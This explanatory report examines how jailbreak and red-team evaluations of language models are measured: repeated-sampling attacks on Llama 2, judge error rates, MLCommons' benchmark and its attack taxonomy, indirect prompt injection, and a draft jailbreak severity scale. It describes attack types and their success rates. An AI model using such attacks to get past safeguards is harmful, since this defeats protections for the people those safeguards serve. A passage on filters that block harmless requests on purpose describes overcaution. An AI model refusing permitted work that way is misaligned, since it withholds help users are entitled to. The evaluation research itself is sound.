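Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues of an attack that changes the settings a model uses to choose its words, one of the bypasses that NIST, OWASP and MITRE don't clearly name. Huang and colleagues reported that the attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, compared with 31% for an established method that adds a computer-generated string to the prompt.

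The settings attack had many more chances to succeed than the rival method, for which the researchers collected only one reply per request. For the settings attack, they collected eight replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in all. They used a scoring program to pick the most promising reply and then judged whether it was a success. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

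Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study with Huang's 100 harmful requests. When they collected one reply per request, the success rate was about 20% under almost all the settings. When they collected 49 replies per request and counted a success if any was harmful, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and repeated tries turned those small chances into successes.

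They also asked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain request. They took 160 plain harmful requests from another study and collected 50 replies to each from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at a very random setting. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, while the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the small difference suggests that much of the reported effect may have come from repeated attempts.

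The best of many tries is still a reasonable measure, because determined attackers do ask again, and OpenAI's attacker budgets exist for that reason. But a rate for hundreds of tries isn't comparable to a rate for one. The phrase "attack success rate" is also misleading here, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, because these studies count how many harmful goals an attacker achieved, not how many individual attacks worked.

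#### Requests that aren't harmful

A test can also fail to measure what it is supposed to. The same 160 requests were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request listed as adult content asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten political requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

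The models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, partly because some of the requests were harmless and the models were right to answer them. A reader could mistake these rates for evidence of weak safeguards. People could agree on the definition of a jailbreak and still make this mistake, because the error was in the choice of requests.

#### Judges that make different mistakes

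Most large tests use a program, often another language model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. If it makes mistakes, the expected result is:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of safe replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time for both. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures follow if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies from the first system (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46), but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60). The second system looks clearly worse although the two are equally safe, and publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the error.

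Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of automated judge often mistook a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made the same mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

#### How far the argument reaches

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* says Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met, but their claim is slightly weaker: that comparisons "often" fail. Their evidence is a handful of well-known papers, mostly on models that are now old, so it shows how comparisons fail but not how often. They cover only attacks that use prompts or change a model's settings, so the fine-tuning row in the invented record would need a separate analysis.

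The argument applies to safeguard reports anyway, because developers publish the same kind of number. A shared vocabulary could help with the authors' first recommendation, to define clearly what a test measures. The other recommendations concern the choice of requests, how testers combine results, and the judge's errors, and no definition in the NIST, OWASP or MITRE documents settles those.

### How MLCommons fixes its terms

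MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, has tried to standardise both the vocabulary and the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get round a system's safeguards and obtain outputs it would normally refuse. The benchmark covers a single text prompt from an attacker who sees only the reply. It leaves out longer conversations, agents and altered model weights, so it measures only part of what MITRE calls a jailbreak.

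Maple and colleagues report that they could not rely on existing usage because there is no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some researchers count any reply without an explicit refusal, others require a real attempt at an answer, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful aim. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the success rates other researchers had published.

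Their own rule scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable. Enablement measures how much it helps someone carry out the act, with 2 meaning specific, usable help. For most kinds of harm, a score of 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply can therefore be a violation if it condemns a crime but explains how to commit it, or if it enthusiastically approves of the crime without explaining anything.

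The benchmark also separates hazards, the kinds of harm, from attacks, the ways of causing it. Its taxonomy lists 17 attack mechanisms and classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, which avoids the overlaps between entries in ATLAS.

The testers sent 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight models with public weights, then sent the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.

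#### The effect of the harms and attacks chosen

Results varied widely between the categories behind the average. The share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Two reports that each covered only one of these categories would have disagreed about whether jailbreaks were a serious threat or made the models slightly safer.

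The type of attack mattered about as much. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues note that encoding may succeed less often because some models can't decode the request. A low success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability rather than a strong safeguard, and a more capable model might produce more unsafe replies.

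The number of messages in a conversation changes results too. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several messages. The difference between the two success rates ranged from −34.74 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55.25 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Because the sign varies, readers can't use a standard correction to convert one kind of result into the other.

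#### What remains uncertain

Maple and colleagues used a group of language models as their judge and report its error rates against human labels. It marked 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe.

These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe replies would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every reply were safe, yet the benchmark reports 18.65% under attack. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the main test, perhaps because more of the replies were plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, and they grade each system against a reference system assessed by the same judge. This cancels errors that affect both systems equally, but not the uneven errors that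 worry Chouldechova and colleagues.

Human reviewers also disagreed, more about why a reply was unsafe than about whether it was. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, and their agreement score was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. A single reviewer labelled the remaining replies in the set of 859.

The benchmark's two versions give the clearest evidence that a shared term does not guarantee comparable results. The Resilience Gap for text systems was 19.8 points in v0.5 and 7.57 in v1.0. The same organisation calculated both figures with the same formula, but Maple and colleagues warn that the fall is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. For the three smaller models in v1.0, the gap was about 21 points, close to the v0.5 figure.

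MLCommons has also sometimes blurred the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page gives the safety rating after a "prompt injection attack" as the jailbreak score.

### Do shared terms help or mislead?

Shared terms are most useful for noticing what a tester has left out. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the paper behind the MLCommons taxonomy, that well-known styles such as role-play dominate informal collections of attacks, so less familiar ones go untested. Without agreed categories, it is also hard to tell whether a better score comes from a stronger model or an easier set of attacks. MLCommons can use its taxonomy to state that v1.0 includes at least one technique from each of its eight categories but does not cover all 17 mechanisms.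 A company could likewise use ATLAS to discover that nobody had tried hiding text in the documents its assistant reads.

A checklist of this kind shows which categories of attack a tester tried but not how thoroughly, so one weak attack is enough to mark a category as covered. Testers may also skip attacks that aren't on the list. The MLCommons taxonomy excludes indirect prompt injection, so a team that tested everything in it could still release an assistant that follows malicious instructions in the web pages it reads.

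Shared names also help companies warn each other about incidents. If a firm reports an indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), others know to look at outside material rather than at their own customers. Identifiers have changed meaning between editions, which could misdirect some of these warnings, but a warning can still be useful if its label is roughly correct. Success rates need more precise labels because how each doubtful case is classified changes the count.

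The main danger of shared terms is that they can make different measurements look equivalent. A reader who saw one rate for "refusal robustness" and another for "policy evasion" would probably ask what each meant, but might just compare the numbers if both reports used the label "AML.T0054". Maple and colleagues describe a version of this problem in research, where comparisons suffer because organisations build different sets of attacks under the same informal labels.

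They would keep the labels but define them more strictly, which would help where the label is the problem. The name "Resilience Gap" did not show that the test had changed between v0.5 and v1.0, but readers could find this out from the published details of the models, requests and attacks. A shared term therefore does little harm when a report also gives the test conditions, but considerable harm when the report gives only the term.

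*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gets closer to comparability because FAR.AI gave all four models the same test. The result holds whatever readers call the attacks, but a buyer worried about hate speech or self-harm would need a different test.

### What software security did

Software security built its common language in stages, starting with the CVE catalogue in 1999 and adding the CVSS severity scale in 2005. A CVE number lets two companies confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, but it doesn't show how severe the flaw is. CVSS uses the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password or has to trick a user into helping, to calculate a score from 0 to 10.

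CVSS scorers still disagree, because several of its questions call for judgement. A product's maker and the US government's National Vulnerability Database sometimes publish different scores for the same CVE number. Security specialists have also added systems for questions CVSS was not meant to answer. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to all three for lessons about scoring jailbreaks.

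Jailbreaks have no real equivalent of the CVE numbers that identify software flaws, and a numbered list of jailbreaks would be harder to maintain than the CVE catalogue. A software flaw exists in particular versions of a program, where an engineer can find and fix it. A jailbreak can work on three tries out of ten, still work when reworded, and stop working when a company adjusts a filter, so it is not obvious whether two reports describe the same one.

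Work on a shared severity standard has progressed further. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic argued that such a standard would help developers sort new findings. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among its partners in writing the standard. Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

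The score comes from four questions: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of target or task it works on, how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic adds up the answers to get a provisional level. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at CJS-0.

Two features of the draft would complicate comparisons. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it, so two teams could agree on every answer and still publish different levels. The score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every scanner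 detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but an average severity score could fall over the years because public tools had improved, even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

The same post lists what Fable 5's filters are supposed to block, and that list may do more than the scale to make reports comparable. For example, writing malware is prohibited, while fixing simple or already identified flaws in code counts as benign. Anthropic says the filters also deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin. A user who gets an answer by rephrasing one of those requests has bypassed a filter without gaining anything dangerous.

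Under this list, the code repair at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute would count as benign if the flaws were simple or already identified. But Anthropic published the list only after the model returned, so the list isn't proof of what the rules were in June.
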